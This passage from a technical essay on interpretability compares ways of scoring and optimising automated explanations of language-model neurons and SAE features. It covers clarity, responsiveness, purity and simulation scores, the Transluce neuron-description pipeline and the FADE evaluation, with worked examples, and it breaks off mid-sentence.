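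The printed formula mishandles ties. If a feature is zero on every text, no pair counts as a win and the formula gives |2 × 0 − 1| = 1, a perfect score for an explanation that activates nothing. This matters for SAE features, which are exactly zero on most texts. The standard AUROC calculation counts a tie as half a win, which gives the correct score of 0. Puri and colleagues' results suggest that their software doesn't follow the printed formula literally. They found a cluster of SAE features with low clarity, whose explanations were too imprecise to activate them strongly. The printed formula would have given many such features high clarity.

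For a rare feature, clarity is roughly the share of generated texts that activate the feature, provided ties count as half. If 5 of 15 generated texts activate it, those 5 do so more strongly than nearly all ordinary sentences, and the other 10 tie with nearly all ordinary sentences. The AUROC is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3, and clarity is 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. Clarity is therefore close to the explanation's precision, with the generated texts standing in for all texts that match the explanation.

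The clarity score depends on what the generator writes. If all 15 texts for "the word stop" contain "don't stop", the broad explanation has a clarity of 1. EleutherAI points out that a generator may also leave out part of what activates a feature, for example by writing about "don't" but not "won't". This omission would not lower any explanation's score.

Clarity can also be low even when the explanation is perfect. If a share *p* of ordinary sentences express the concept and activate the feature just as strongly, expected clarity is at most about 1 − *p*. A feature for something that appears in half of all sentences would get about 0.5.

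The absolute value accounts for features that encode a concept with low or negative activations, as some neurons might. However, an explanation whose texts reliably lower the activation then gets as good a score as one whose texts raise it.

### Responsiveness and purity

FADE uses only natural text to measure responsiveness and purity. Puri and colleagues draw 500 sentences for each feature, 50 from those with the strongest activations and 450 from the rest. They divide the 450 equally between the bottom half of the activation range, the next quarter, the next fifth and the top twentieth.

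GPT-4o mini rates each sentence 0 if it doesn't express the concept, 1 if it does so vaguely or partially, and 2 if it clearly does. FADE then discards the sentences rated 1, which is also the least reliable rating. When Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o, the two agreed on 93% of the sentences GPT-4o rated 0 and 79% of those it rated 2, but only 45% of those it rated 1. If fewer than 15 sentences express the concept, FADE rates another 500.

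This sampling rarely includes weak activations of very rare features. A feature that fires on one sentence in 10,000 fires on about 540 in the evaluation set. If the test includes the 50 strongest, the other 490 are spread among the 272,000 sentences in the top twentieth, from which FADE draws about 112. On average, the sample contains 0.2 of those 490 sentences. Detection uses ten texts from each tenth of the activating range, so it tests such a feature's weak activations much more thoroughly.

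Responsiveness uses the same formula as clarity, with the sentences rated 2 in place of the generated texts and those rated 0 in place of the ordinary ones. Purity uses the same ratings but measures average precision. FADE lowers a threshold through the activations from the highest to the lowest. At each threshold *j*, it takes the sentences at or above the threshold and calculates their precision *p_j*, the share that express the concept, and their recall *r_j*, the share of all concept sentences that they include. Then

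$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

Only thresholds that add a concept sentence contribute to the sum, so when no activations are tied, purity is the average of the precision at each concept sentence.

If 20 sentences are ranked by activation and those at ranks 2, 4 and 5 express the concept, there are 3 × 17 = 51 pairs of one concept sentence and one other sentence. The concept sentence at rank 2 ranks above 16 of the 17 others, and those at ranks 4 and 5 each rank above 15, so the concept sentence ranks higher in 46 pairs. Responsiveness is 2 × 46/51 − 1 = 0.80. Purity is the average of the fractions of concept sentences in the top two, top four and top five, which are 1/2, 2/4 and 3/5, so it is 0.53.

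The two results differ because most of the wins come from the 15 sentences below rank 5, which do not affect purity. Adding 80 more unrelated sentences at the bottom of the ranking would raise responsiveness to 0.97 but leave purity at 0.53, and two of the five strongest activations would still be unrelated to the concept.

Purity and responsiveness also differ in scale. A random ranking has a responsiveness near 0, but its purity is roughly the share of concept sentences in the sample, here 0.15. So a purity of 0.5 can be far above chance when the concept is rare, but is no better than chance when the concept appears in half the sample.

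### "Precision" in two directions

EleutherAI and FADE use "precision" for opposite things. EleutherAI treats the explanation as a classifier that predicts whether the feature fires, while FADE treats the feature as a classifier that predicts whether a text expresses the concept.

In the opening example, the explanation "stop after don't" had a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. If we treat the feature as the classifier instead, the two values swap. The feature fires at 20 places, and 10 of them fit the concept, so its precision is 1/2. It fires at all 10 places that fit, so its recall is 1.

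Low purity therefore often means that the explanation has low recall. It misses some of the feature's strong activations, either because its wording is too narrow or because the feature has another meaning.

But an overly broad explanation also lowers purity. The sum runs until it includes every sentence that expresses the concept. If the explanation is too broad, many of those sentences don't activate the feature, so they enter the sum only when the threshold reaches zero, along with all the unrelated sentences.

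Suppose that a sample of 500 sentences has the opening example's 60 uses of "stop", 20 of them after "don't" or "won't", each in its own sentence, that the feature fires equally strongly each time, and that the raters and scorers make no mistakes. Suppose also that a generator given "the word stop" writes "don't stop", "won't stop" and other uses in the same proportions. With ties counted as half a win, and tied sentences entering the purity sum together, the scores are:

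| Explanation | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| "stop after don't" | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| "stop after don't or won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Purity is low and almost the same for both wrong explanations, so it indicates an error but not which kind. Clarity and responsiveness are low only for the broad explanation. Detection scores the broad explanation higher than the other wrong one.

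The 40 other uses of "stop" make a large difference here, and a natural sample would have far fewer. If they make up one token in 10,000, the 450 sentences that FADE draws from outside the strongest activations would contain about one. With one such sentence instead of 40, the broad explanation would score 0.95 on both responsiveness and purity and almost exactly 1 on detection. Its clarity would still be 0.33, because the generator writes the near misses. This is the main reason to measure clarity alongside scores based on natural text.

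Boggust and colleagues group the criteria more simply, comparing clarity to precision, and detection, fuzzing, responsiveness and purity to recall. They expect narrow explanations to score low on the last four. This fits their test set of 50 activating texts and 50 random ones. "Stop after don't" would have a responsiveness of 0.67 there, because a third of the texts that don't fit it still activate the feature. In the sample of 500, the explanation's responsiveness is 0.98, because only 10 of the 490 texts that don't fit it activate the feature. Responsiveness therefore penalises a narrow explanation less when the tester includes more texts that don't activate the feature.

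### What each criterion catches

| Criterion | Where the texts come from | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Natural texts: activating ones of every strength, and random silent ones | Leaving out weak activations or a second meaning | Being too broad, if near misses are rare; naming the wrong word in the right kind of text |
| Fuzzing | Activating texts, some with marks on the wrong tokens | Naming the wrong word | Leaving out the context that the word needs |
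| Surprisal | Activating and random silent texts | Describing something that doesn't help to predict the activating texts | Being too broad, if near misses are rare |
| Embedding | Activating and random silent texts | Naming the wrong topic | Being too broad, if near misses are rare; it also underrates good explanations about single words |
| Clarity | Texts that a model writes from the explanation, compared with natural sentences | Being too broad, or leaving out necessary context | Being too narrow, or leaving out a second meaning |
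| Responsiveness | Natural sentences: the strongest activations and a spread of weaker ones | Matching many sentences on which the feature is silent, if the sample has them | Leaving out some strong activations, if the sample has many silent sentences |
| Purity | The same sentences and ratings as responsiveness | Leaving out strong activations; being too broad, if the sample has near misses | Being too broad, if near misses are rare |

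Puri and colleagues' examples show that an explanation can score high on some FADE measures and low on others. The explanation "belt", for a feature that responds to "under someone's belt", has low clarity but high responsiveness and purity. A model asked for texts about belts is unlikely to use that expression. In the natural sample, most sentences that mention a belt were probably drawn from the feature's strongest activations, which the expression causes.

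A feature explained as the token "self" in object-oriented programming has the same pattern. Its clarity is low, its responsiveness is 0.93 and its purity is 0.81. The feature doesn't fire on every "self", so the explanation lacks some condition. The feature also fires on a few other tokens. The responsiveness score alone would give little reason to revise the explanation.

Low purity has different causes in two other cases. One feature's explanation describes the main concept correctly, and Puri and colleagues attribute the low purity to the feature's other, unrelated meanings. Another feature has both low responsiveness and low purity, which they attribute to an explanation that is too broad. The first feature needs a longer explanation that lists the other meanings, while better wording could fix the second feature's explanation.

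The feature for "each" also fires on unrelated words, which lowers its clarity as well as its purity. Ordinary sentences often activate it, so the generated texts about "each" don't stand out from them. For a feature like this, clarity no longer approximates the explanation's precision, because the score would be low even if every generated text activated the feature.

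## How are explainers optimised against simulation scores?

The simplest way to optimise explanations for the simulation score is best-of-*k* selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of *k* explanations and leaves the explainer unchanged. Imitation trains the explainer to write explanations like the selected ones. Reinforcement learning scores the explanations that the explainer writes during training, then makes it more likely to write the high-scoring ones again and less likely to repeat the low-scoring ones.

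These methods differ in how much they can change what the explainer writes. Suppose one wording would score very high but comes up only once in 1,000 attempts. Picking the best of 50 attempts will find it about 5% of the time. Imitation makes the wording more common, and reinforcement learning could make the explainer use it almost every time. This is useful if the wording is accurate but harmful if it only exploits a weakness in the simulator.

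The best-documented example is from October 2024, when the research organisation Transluce explained every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Transluce combined selection and imitation to do this.

### Sampling many explanations and keeping one

Llama's neurons can have large negative values as well as large positive ones, so Choi and colleagues explained the two directions separately. One neuron, for example, is strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast" and strongly negative on texts about the Pacific Northwest. The model has 458,752 neurons, so they needed 917,504 explanations.

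Choi and colleagues took the texts from a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web pages, and split them into training, validation and test sets. For each neuron and direction, the explainer received 10 to 20 of the most strongly activating texts from the training set, with double braces around the tokens that activated the neuron most. It also received one worked example.

The explainer then wrote *k* candidate explanations. Each prompt had a different selection of texts and a randomly chosen worked example, because sampling the same explanation 25 times would be no better than sampling it once. Adding more worked examples lowered the scores, and so did asking the explainer to reason step by step. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes made the candidates less varied. But they note that extra examples also lowered the score when the explainer wrote only one candidate,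 which a lack of variety can't explain.

Candidate explanations for a single neuron can have very different scores. For one neuron in the last layer, four of the five published candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.28. They mentioned technical terms, official documentation, capital letters and stability. The fifth listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. A candidate picked at random from the five would score 0.25 on average.

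Choi and colleagues scored each candidate on a top-and-random set: the 20 validation texts with the strongest activations and 5 random ones. Each text has at most 95 tokens, including a fixed 30-token chat opening, so the five random texts contain at most 325 tokens beyond the opening. This leaves few chances for a near miss, so selection does little to weed out broad explanations such as "the word stop".

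The average score of the best candidate rose quickly over the first few samples and then more slowly. Choi and colleagues found that it followed a power law that levels off. A curve of this kind has the form

$$\text{score}(k) = a - b\,k^{-c}$$

where *a* is the limit that the score approaches and *b* and *c* are positive constants. A curve fitted to the results for up to 25 samples correctly predicted the average scores for 26 to 50. This lets a developer estimate in advance how much more sampling will help.

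### Training a simulator on its predecessor's choices

Scoring this many candidates with a prompted simulator would have been too expensive, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model whose neurons they were explaining, to act as the simulator. Given an explanation and a text, it predicts a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token.

A simulator should learn from accurate explanations, but Choi and colleagues had no supply of these, so they trained theirs in two stages. They first trained a simulator on about 105,000 pairs from about 2,100 neurons, each pair matching a text with a randomly chosen candidate explanation. Many of these explanations were presumably poor, which would teach the simulator not to rely on explanations too much. They then used this simulator to rank the candidates for 2,000 other neurons, and trained the final simulator on the highest-ranked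 explanation for each neuron and direction, paired with five texts.

### Training the explainer on the winners

Choi and colleagues used the final simulator to rank 50 candidate explanations from GPT-4o mini for each direction of 2,000 random neurons. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to write the top-ranked explanation when given the activating texts, a process they call distillation. They used the fine-tuned version to write 25 candidates for each direction of every neuron in the model being explained, and published the top-ranked ones as a database. Finally, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the database's explanations of 8,000 neurons.

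The simulation score therefore affected the results at several points:

| Candidates | Ranked by | Use of the winners |
|---|---|---|
| Several per neuron from a prompted explainer | First simulator | Training the final simulator |
| 50 per neuron from the original GPT-4o mini | Final simulator | Training GPT-4o mini |
| 25 per neuron from the trained GPT-4o mini | Final simulator | The published database, and training Llama |

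Training on the winners made sampling more efficient. Choi and colleagues estimate that the original GPT-4o mini would need about 150 samples to match the score that the trained version reaches with 50. The trained version's fitted curve also has a higher limit. This could mean that it writes good explanations that the original never would, or that the original writes them too rarely to affect a curve fitted to 25 samples.

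The trained Llama scored slightly higher than the GPT-4o mini it had learned from, but it started from the same model as the simulator. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* recommends using different models as explainer and simulator, because an explanation could otherwise score well by using a code that people can't read or a concept that both models misunderstand. Since the improvement was small, a code or misunderstanding shared by the two models could account for it. Scoring the explanations with a simulator from another developer would be a simple check.

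### What the pipeline cost and achieved

Labelling the whole model took about 23 million candidate explanations, which cost $15,951 to write and $5,174 to score, or about $0.046 per neuron in total. OpenAI's scores for GPT-2 were mostly close to 0, but in the Transluce database the most common scores in each layer were close to 0.5 or higher. Not all of this improvement comes from the method. Choi and colleagues point out that they also used a different subject model and different texts, and that even their version of OpenAI's prompt format scored higher than OpenAI had reported.

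Most of the project's published scores come from the validation texts, which Choi and colleagues also used to select the explanations. Scoring the selected explanations again on the test texts would have taken another 116 hours of GPU time. Selection tends to inflate scores because a candidate explanation can win partly by luck. For instance, if 25 candidates were equally good and random error in their scores had a standard deviation of 0.02, the winner's score would be too high by about 0.04 on average.

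On a sample of 100 neurons, validation and test scores were highly correlated and differed by 0.04 on average, which is about how much selection inflated the scores. The explanations therefore did not depend much on the particular texts used to select them. But the same simulator produced both sets of scores, so a wording that exploits one of its quirks would do equally well on the validation and test texts.

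### The comparison with a human expert

Choi and colleagues also compared the database's explanations with human ones. Four people first explained several random neurons. The person whose explanations consistently scored highest, one of the paper's authors, then explained 100. This person saw the same kind of activating texts as the explainer but not the explainer's answers. The work took six hours, or about 3.6 minutes per neuron.

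The human expert was optimising the simulation score too. After writing an explanation, the expert could check its score on the validation texts and revise it, and wrote 3.01 explanations per neuron on average. The trained GPT-4o mini wrote 25. For both, Choi and colleagues kept the explanation with the highest validation score and measured it on the test texts:

| Simulator | Automated explanations | Human explanations | Neurons on which the automated one won |
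|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The prompted simulator is an important check, because the other simulator was fine-tuned on explanations by a similar explainer and might have been biased towards their style. With the prompted simulator, the automated explanations' lead shrank from 0.06 to 0.04, but all the scores were lower, and the automated average was about 11% or 12% above the human one with both simulators. The style of the explanations therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for the lead, though the evidence from the prompted simulator is weaker (p = 0.02, compared with 4 × 10⁻⁹ for the fine-tuned one).

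In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people. The Transluce result doesn't directly reverse this finding, because it compares 25 samples from a trained model with about three attempts by a person. For the automated explainer, most of the benefit of sampling came from the first few candidates, so a person given a few more attempts might have caught up. The comparison also can't show whose explanations would be more useful to a reader, since the person was trying to get a high score from the simulator.

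### Explaining a feature from its direction

The Transluce explainer still needs texts that activate each neuron, and finding them means running the subject model on a huge amount of text. Some newer explainers skip this step and write an explanation from the feature's direction alone, which is the list of numbers that represents the feature inside the subject model.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025, trained Llama-3.1-8B to explain SAE features from its own activations. They insert a feature's direction into the explainer's prompt in place of a word and ask what kind of input activates it. The paper defines the ideal answer as the explanation *E* with the highest simulation score:

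$$\arg\max_E \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{corr}_t\big(a(x,t),\, \hat{a}(x,t,E)\big)\right]$$

Here *a* is the real activation at token *t* of text *x*, and *â* is the simulator's prediction. This score computes a correlation for each text and averages them, while Choi and colleagues pooled all the tokens. Activation here also means how closely the model's internal state at a token aligns with the feature's direction, and this value is rarely exactly zero. The two projects' scores are therefore not comparable.

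In practice, Li and colleagues took the explanations for training from Neuronpedia. Their explainer learned to reproduce these labels word by word, so the simulation score was not what it was trained to maximise. They then measured two things on 1,550 features that they had kept out of training. GPT-4.1 mini rated how similar each new explanation was to the Neuronpedia label, and a simulator trained with Transluce's method calculated the simulation score:

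| Source of the explanation | Similarity to Neuronpedia label | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 0.762 | 0.451 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five attempts | 0.401 | 0.364 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.585 | 0.337 |
| The feature's own Neuronpedia label | 1.000 | 0.433 |

The trained explainer scored slightly higher than the labels it had learned to imitate. This is possible because many labels contain errors that follow no pattern, and a model trained on thousands of labels learns what they have in common rather than each mistake. Li and colleagues inspected 100 of the explanations that the judge had rated as completely unlike the label. They attributed the mismatch to the label in 43.5% of cases and to the explainer in about 27%. One feature fires on phrases such as "rather than". Its label mentions technical terms about computation, while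 the trained explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

An explainer can therefore improve its simulation score without being optimised for it. But the simulator in this study had also learned from Neuronpedia labels, so it might be better at using explanations written in their style. This could exaggerate the trained explainer's lead over the untrained one. The simulator's familiarity with the style is less likely to explain the trained explainer's lead over the labels themselves, which have the same style.

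Li and colleagues attribute part of the success to the explainer and the subject model sharing internal representations. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 0.395 when it had to learn from scratch how to translate the smaller model's directions into its own, and 0.452 with a translation trained in advance. Sharing representations also reduced the need for data. The small Llama reached 80% of its final simulation score with 1,024 training features per layer, 0.8% of the total.

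Transluce has published the simulator from this study and describes it as a tool for scoring candidate explanations. Other developers could use its scores to choose which explanations to train on, as in the 2024 project.

### Filtering the labels instead

A developer can also improve the training explanations by discarding features whose labels seem unreliable. *Activation Oracles* (2025), about models that answer questions about activations, describes a trial of this using the detection score. The explanations covered 20,000 features from each SAE, and the roughly 15,000 per SAE that scored above 80% went into the training data. Unlike best-of-*k* selection, which keeps every feature even if its best explanation is poor, filtering removes the hard features, so the explainer is not trained on them.

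*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) also relies on filtering. Its explainer, a Gemma 3 model from Google, receives a fixed prompt and an SAE feature's direction, which is inserted partway through the model's layers. It sees no texts that activate the feature. The explainer learns to match Neuronpedia labels that a language-model judge has approved. The judge checks whether the activating texts share a coherent pattern, whether the label is specific, and whether the texts consistently support it.

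The main measure is reference agreement, the share of features for which a judge decides that the new explanation agrees with the Neuronpedia label. Training raised the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, from 1.6% to 52.3% on features that met the same standard as the training data, and from 1.2% to 56.1% on a sample that met a stricter standard. Training on 1,500 of the 48,000 labelled features was enough for most of this gain, reaching 36.4% and 41.3% on the two sets.

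The main practical benefit is that explaining a new SAE's features no longer requires searching a large collection of texts. Without further training, the explainer reached 64.4% agreement on another SAE for the same layer of the same model. Meng and colleagues also connected the explainer to smaller Gemma models by training a simple translation between the models' internal representations. For one layer of the 1-billion-parameter model, this worked slightly better than training that model to explain its own features, but for the 4-billion-parameter model it worked worse.

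*SAEVerbalizer* does not report a simulation score, so its results can't show whether the new explanations predict activations better than the old ones. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with a label does not prove that an explanation is correct. In one example, a feature always activates most strongly on the word "forever". Their explainer outputs "forever", while the Neuronpedia label describes lasting or eternal states. Scoring by agreement with the label can't reward the new explanation for being more exact.

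### Reinforcement learning on other scores

There is no known published case of an explainer of neurons or SAE features trained by reinforcement learning on the simulation score itself. The closest is He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, who train on a different score. Their explainer also receives a feature's direction and starts by imitating Neuronpedia labels. It then writes several candidates for each of a new set of features. Another language model writes texts from each candidate, and the subject model processes them. If *a_t* is the feature's activation on text *t*, a candidate *e* with the set of texts *T* scores

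$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T} a_t$$

Like clarity, this score tests texts written from the explanation. But clarity takes every text into account. This score depends only on the strongest activation, so a candidate can score well if one of its texts activates the feature strongly, even if the others don't activate it at all.

For training, He and colleagues pair the best candidate with one that scored clearly lower, preferably the best of the lower-scoring ones so that the contrast is hard to learn. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on such pairs instead of using the scores directly. For a winner *w* and a loser *l*, it minimises

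$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right)$$

where *π* is the probability that the explainer assigns to an explanation, *π₀* is the probability before this round of training, and *σ* is the logistic function. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser, and *β* controls how strongly training holds the explainer near its starting point. After one round, the improved explainer writes new candidates for a second. DPO is therefore between imitation and reinforcement learning, since the explainer learns from its own scored attempts but receives new scores only between rounds.

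On features from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the first round raised generative accuracy by 26 percentage points over imitation alone. Generative accuracy measures how well texts written from the explanation activate the feature. The input score, a separate measure of how well the explanation captures what activates the feature, rose by about 20 points. The second round improved both further.

Comparison with other explainers suggests that the gains were greatest on generative accuracy, the measure most like the training score. He et al. tested their explainer against Neuronpedia's labels, including those written by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two layers in each of three subject models. On average, it scored 5.6 points higher than the best alternative in each layer on generative accuracy, but only 2.8 points higher on the input score, where it lost in one layer. They do not report simulation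 scores, so the effect of this training on those scores is unknown.

Simulators have provided rewards for other kinds of explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to explain their own behaviour. It scores an explanation by how well a simulator can use it to predict the model's answers, whereas the simulation score uses predictions of a feature's activations. An explanation such as "I refuse prompts that contain the word 'bomb'" would score well if it were true, even though the rule is bad.

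Natural language autoencoders apply a similar idea to a model's internal state at a single token. As *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) describes, one model explains the state in words and another tries to reconstruct it from those words alone. If *h* is the real state, scaled to length 1, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction, the reward is

$$-\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

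The explainer and simulator first train on supervised examples, then train together on the same explanations. Choi and colleagues, by contrast, finished training their simulator before using it to choose explanations for the explainer to imitate. Training both models at once creates more opportunity for a private code to develop between them.

Nobody seems to have published the same kind of training for the simulation score, and the compute required doesn't fully explain why. Transluce's fine-tuned simulator scored about 23 million explanations in 2,891 GPU hours. At that rate, scoring a million explanations during a reinforcement-learning run would take about 126 GPU hours.

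## What is lost when explanations are optimised for simulation?

The most direct evidence comes from the FADE paper, in which Puri and colleagues scored the explanations in Transluce's database. Transluce had chosen those explanations by simulation score, and the explainer that wrote them had learned from earlier explanations chosen the same way. The explanations did well on clarity, which tests whether texts written from an explanation activate the neuron. They did badly on purity, because many of the neurons' strongest activations had nothing to do with the explained concept. The cause of this mismatch has not been established.

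### What FADE found

Puri and colleagues took 1,000 random neurons from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared the 10% of explanations with the highest simulation scores to the whole sample. They also compared Transluce's explanations to their own for the same neurons.

Their own method, MaxAct\*, finds the 1,000 sentences that activate a neuron most strongly in a training set of 88.7 million, draws a few of them at random, and asks a language model what they have in common. It doesn't rank candidates by any score.

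| Comparison | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce's top 10% by simulation score, relative to all of its explanations | Marginally higher | Marginally higher | Lower |
| MaxAct\*, relative to Transluce | Slightly lower | Clearly higher | Clearly higher |

Most MaxAct\* explanations had high purity scores, while Transluce's were generally low. MaxAct\* explanations also scored slightly higher on faithfulness, the effect on the model's output.

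For example, Transluce's explanation of neuron 5183 describes names such as "Bryson", "Bryony" and "Brianna", and has a simulation score of 0.77. It scores well on clarity and responsiveness too, but its purity is close to zero because the neuron also fires on "is" in certain contexts and on some patterns in computer code. The MaxAct\* explanation, "Presence and significance of the word 'is'", has lower clarity and responsiveness but much higher purity, and Puri and colleagues consider it more accurate. Both are incomplete, since a full explanation would mention the names, "is" and the code.

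An explanation can score high on responsiveness and near zero on purity when its concept is rare. Suppose FADE rates 1,000 sentences and only five contain such a name, and those five rank 60th, 70th, 80th, 90th and 100th by activation. Each ranks above more than 90% of the other sentences, so responsiveness is 0.85. But only 1 of the top 60 sentences contains a name, and 5 of the top 100, so purity is 0.04.

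Purity also favours explanations of common concepts, because a random ranking scores higher when more of the sentences express the concept. If "is" appeared in a fifth of the sentences, an explanation about "is" would score about 0.2 by chance, while the explanation about names would score about 0.005. Concept frequency may therefore account for some of the gap between the two explanations of neuron 5183. It can't account for the whole difference between the two methods, because MaxAct\* also had higher responsiveness, which doesn't depend on frequency.

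### Is the simulation score to blame?

Puri and colleagues attribute the difference to Transluce's explainer having been fine-tuned on explanations chosen for their simulation scores. They think the simulation score is closely related to clarity but neglects responsiveness and purity. This account is plausible, but they could not test it because they had no explanations from the same explainer without the training or the selection.

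The two sets of explanations were also based on different data. Transluce's explainer saw chatbot conversations and passages from web pages, while MaxAct\* used single sentences from the Pile. FADE tests explanations on Pile sentences too, which gives MaxAct\* an advantage. MaxAct\*'s examples also came from nearly the same part of the activation range as the sentences that matter most for purity. It draws from the top 0.0011% of its training sentences, and the 50 strongest sentences in a FADE test are the top 0.0009% of the evaluation set. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the data may explain part of the result.

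They also used FADE's results to improve the MaxAct\* prompts. They seem to have done this on another model, Gemma 2, so the prompts were not fitted to these particular neurons. Still, prompts revised using FADE's results are likely to score better on its metrics.

Another possible cause is the sign of the activations. Transluce wrote one explanation for each neuron's positive activations and another for its negative ones. FADE samples sentences by the largest absolute activation. If a neuron's strongest activations include both signs, an explanation of one sign can look impure even if it is complete for that sign.

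None of this affects the comparison between the top 10% and the rest, because all of those explanations came from Transluce. But the two groups explain different neurons. If one meaning of a polysemantic neuron is very easy to describe and activates it most strongly, the neuron's explanation could get a high simulation score and low purity, no matter how the explainer was trained. So the comparison shows that a high simulation score is a poor way to find explanations with high purity, but not that choosing the highest-scoring explanation for a given neuron lowers purity.

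### Why both kinds of error go unpunished

Transluce's explanations have high clarity and low purity, which is typical of explanations that leave out part of what activates a neuron. Broad explanations usually have low clarity. The results therefore seem to contradict the common criticism that simulation is biased toward recall, though Puri and colleagues themselves write that it tends to favour "broad, high-level explanations".

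An explanation can be too broad or too narrow and still get a high score because of how the test texts are chosen. Choi and colleagues included five random texts to penalise broad explanations, but so few texts rarely include one that fits a broad explanation without activating the feature. The other 20 texts are those that activate the feature most strongly, so an explanation can leave out weaker activations without lowering its score.

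Which error is more common depends on the explanations the explainer tends to write. Transluce gave its explainer only strongly activating texts, which tend to produce specific explanations that miss the feature's weaker activations.

The scoring method also favours specific wording, because the simulator has to predict the activation of every token, and in most texts only a few tokens activate the neuron. If an explanation names a topic, the simulator has to infer which words about that topic matter, while a list identifies those words directly. This may be why the list of fragments such as "ab" and "stab" scored so much higher than the other candidates for its neuron. A model asked to write texts from a word list will probably use those words, so a list should also improve clarity.

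Leaving out weak activations cannot by itself explain a purity near zero, however. Purity is calculated from the strongest activation downwards, so an explanation that covers the strongest ones should get some credit. For neuron 5183, unrelated sentences must have ranked above most sentences with names in FADE's sample. Yet names were presumably common among the texts with the strongest activations in Transluce's data, or the explanation would not have scored 0.77. This mismatch most likely comes from the different texts and the treatment of negative activations, so it is evidence that the data affect the result as well as the choice of score.

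### How selection moves the other criteria

A toy model shows how much selection by one score could change another. It is an illustration, not a fit to Transluce's data. Suppose that an explainer writes *k* candidates for a feature. Let *S* be a candidate's simulation score and *C* its score on another criterion, both measured in standard deviations from the average candidate for that feature. If both are normally distributed and have correlation *ρ*, then

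$$C = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where *ε* is the part of *C* that is unrelated to *S*. Choosing the candidate with the highest *S* does not change the average of *ε*, which stays at zero. The expected value of *C* for the winner is therefore *ρ* times the expected value of the highest *S*. For 25 candidates, the highest *S* is 1.97 on average.

| Candidates | Gain in simulation score | Change in a criterion with *ρ* = 0.2 | Change in a criterion with *ρ* = −0.1 |
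|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | +0.23 | −0.12 |
| 25 | 1.97 | +0.39 | −0.20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | +0.45 | −0.22 |

Selecting explanations by simulation score also improves every criterion that is positively correlated with that score, though usually by much less than it improves the score itself. It makes a criterion worse only if the correlation is negative. If simulation score and purity are uncorrelated, Transluce's purity would have been just as low without selection.

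How much is lost by optimising explanations for simulation depends on how simulation scores correlate with other scores across candidate explanations of the same feature. Published correlations, such as those in Paulo and colleagues' comparison of five scores, are mostly across different features. These can be much higher, because a feature that is easy to explain tends to do well on every score. Two criteria could therefore be positively correlated across features and still conflict when a developer chooses between explanations of one feature.

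A similar calculation applies to FADE's top 10%, this time using the correlation across neurons. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so another criterion should be higher by 1.75 standard deviations times its correlation with the simulation score. The small gains in clarity and responsiveness suggest correlations slightly above zero, and the drop in purity suggests a negative one. FADE scores are often far from normally distributed, so the signs of these estimates are more reliable than their sizes.

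The model can also help separate the effects of training and selection. Choi and colleagues estimate that the best of 50 samples from the trained explainer scores about as well as the best of 150 from the original. In the model, the best of 150 is 2.65 standard deviations above average and the best of 50 is 2.25. Training therefore raised the average candidate by about 0.4 standard deviations, assuming it did not change how much the candidates varied. Choosing the best of 25 candidates at the end added another 1.97, about five times as much. If optimisation did lower purity, selection may have caused most of the drop, although Puri and colleagues blame the training. The ratio is rough, because real scores can't exceed 1 and so level off faster than a normal distribution implies.

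Optimising for one score can improve another. For example, the training that He and colleagues used also raised the input score, which it did not target. We would expect this if the two scores are positively correlated between candidates.

The model leaves out rare wordings that exploit a scorer's weaknesses. Such a wording could score extremely high and still be useless, and an average correlation would not reveal it. These wordings matter more for reinforcement learning than for a choice among 25 candidates.

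### Conflicting advice about prompts

The choice of score also affects advice about writing the explainer's prompt. Transluce and FADE's developers disagree on two points of this advice, though their reasons may have little to do with the scores they use.

Two studies disagree about how to show activations. Choi and colleagues got higher simulation scores by marking the activating tokens with braces than by giving a number for every token. Puri and colleagues got slightly better results with numbers, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With numbers, clarity for SAE features rose from 0.57 to 0.59, responsiveness from 0.78 to 0.80 and purity from 0.69 to 0.72. For neurons, clarity stayed at 0.67 and purity rose from 0.61 to 0.64.

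But the two projects tested different numerical formats. Transluce used OpenAI's, which interrupts the text with an activation after every token. FADE's prompt shows each sentence normally and then lists the most strongly activating words with their values. Lee and colleagues had already found that a format of this kind gets a higher simulation score than OpenAI's. All three results are consistent if breaking up the text makes it hard to read and the numbers themselves do little harm. FADE's braces also carried more information than Transluce's, since they distinguished weaker activations from stronger ones.

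The other disagreement, about worked examples, is harder to resolve. More examples lowered the simulation score in Transluce's tests, but in FADE's they helped:

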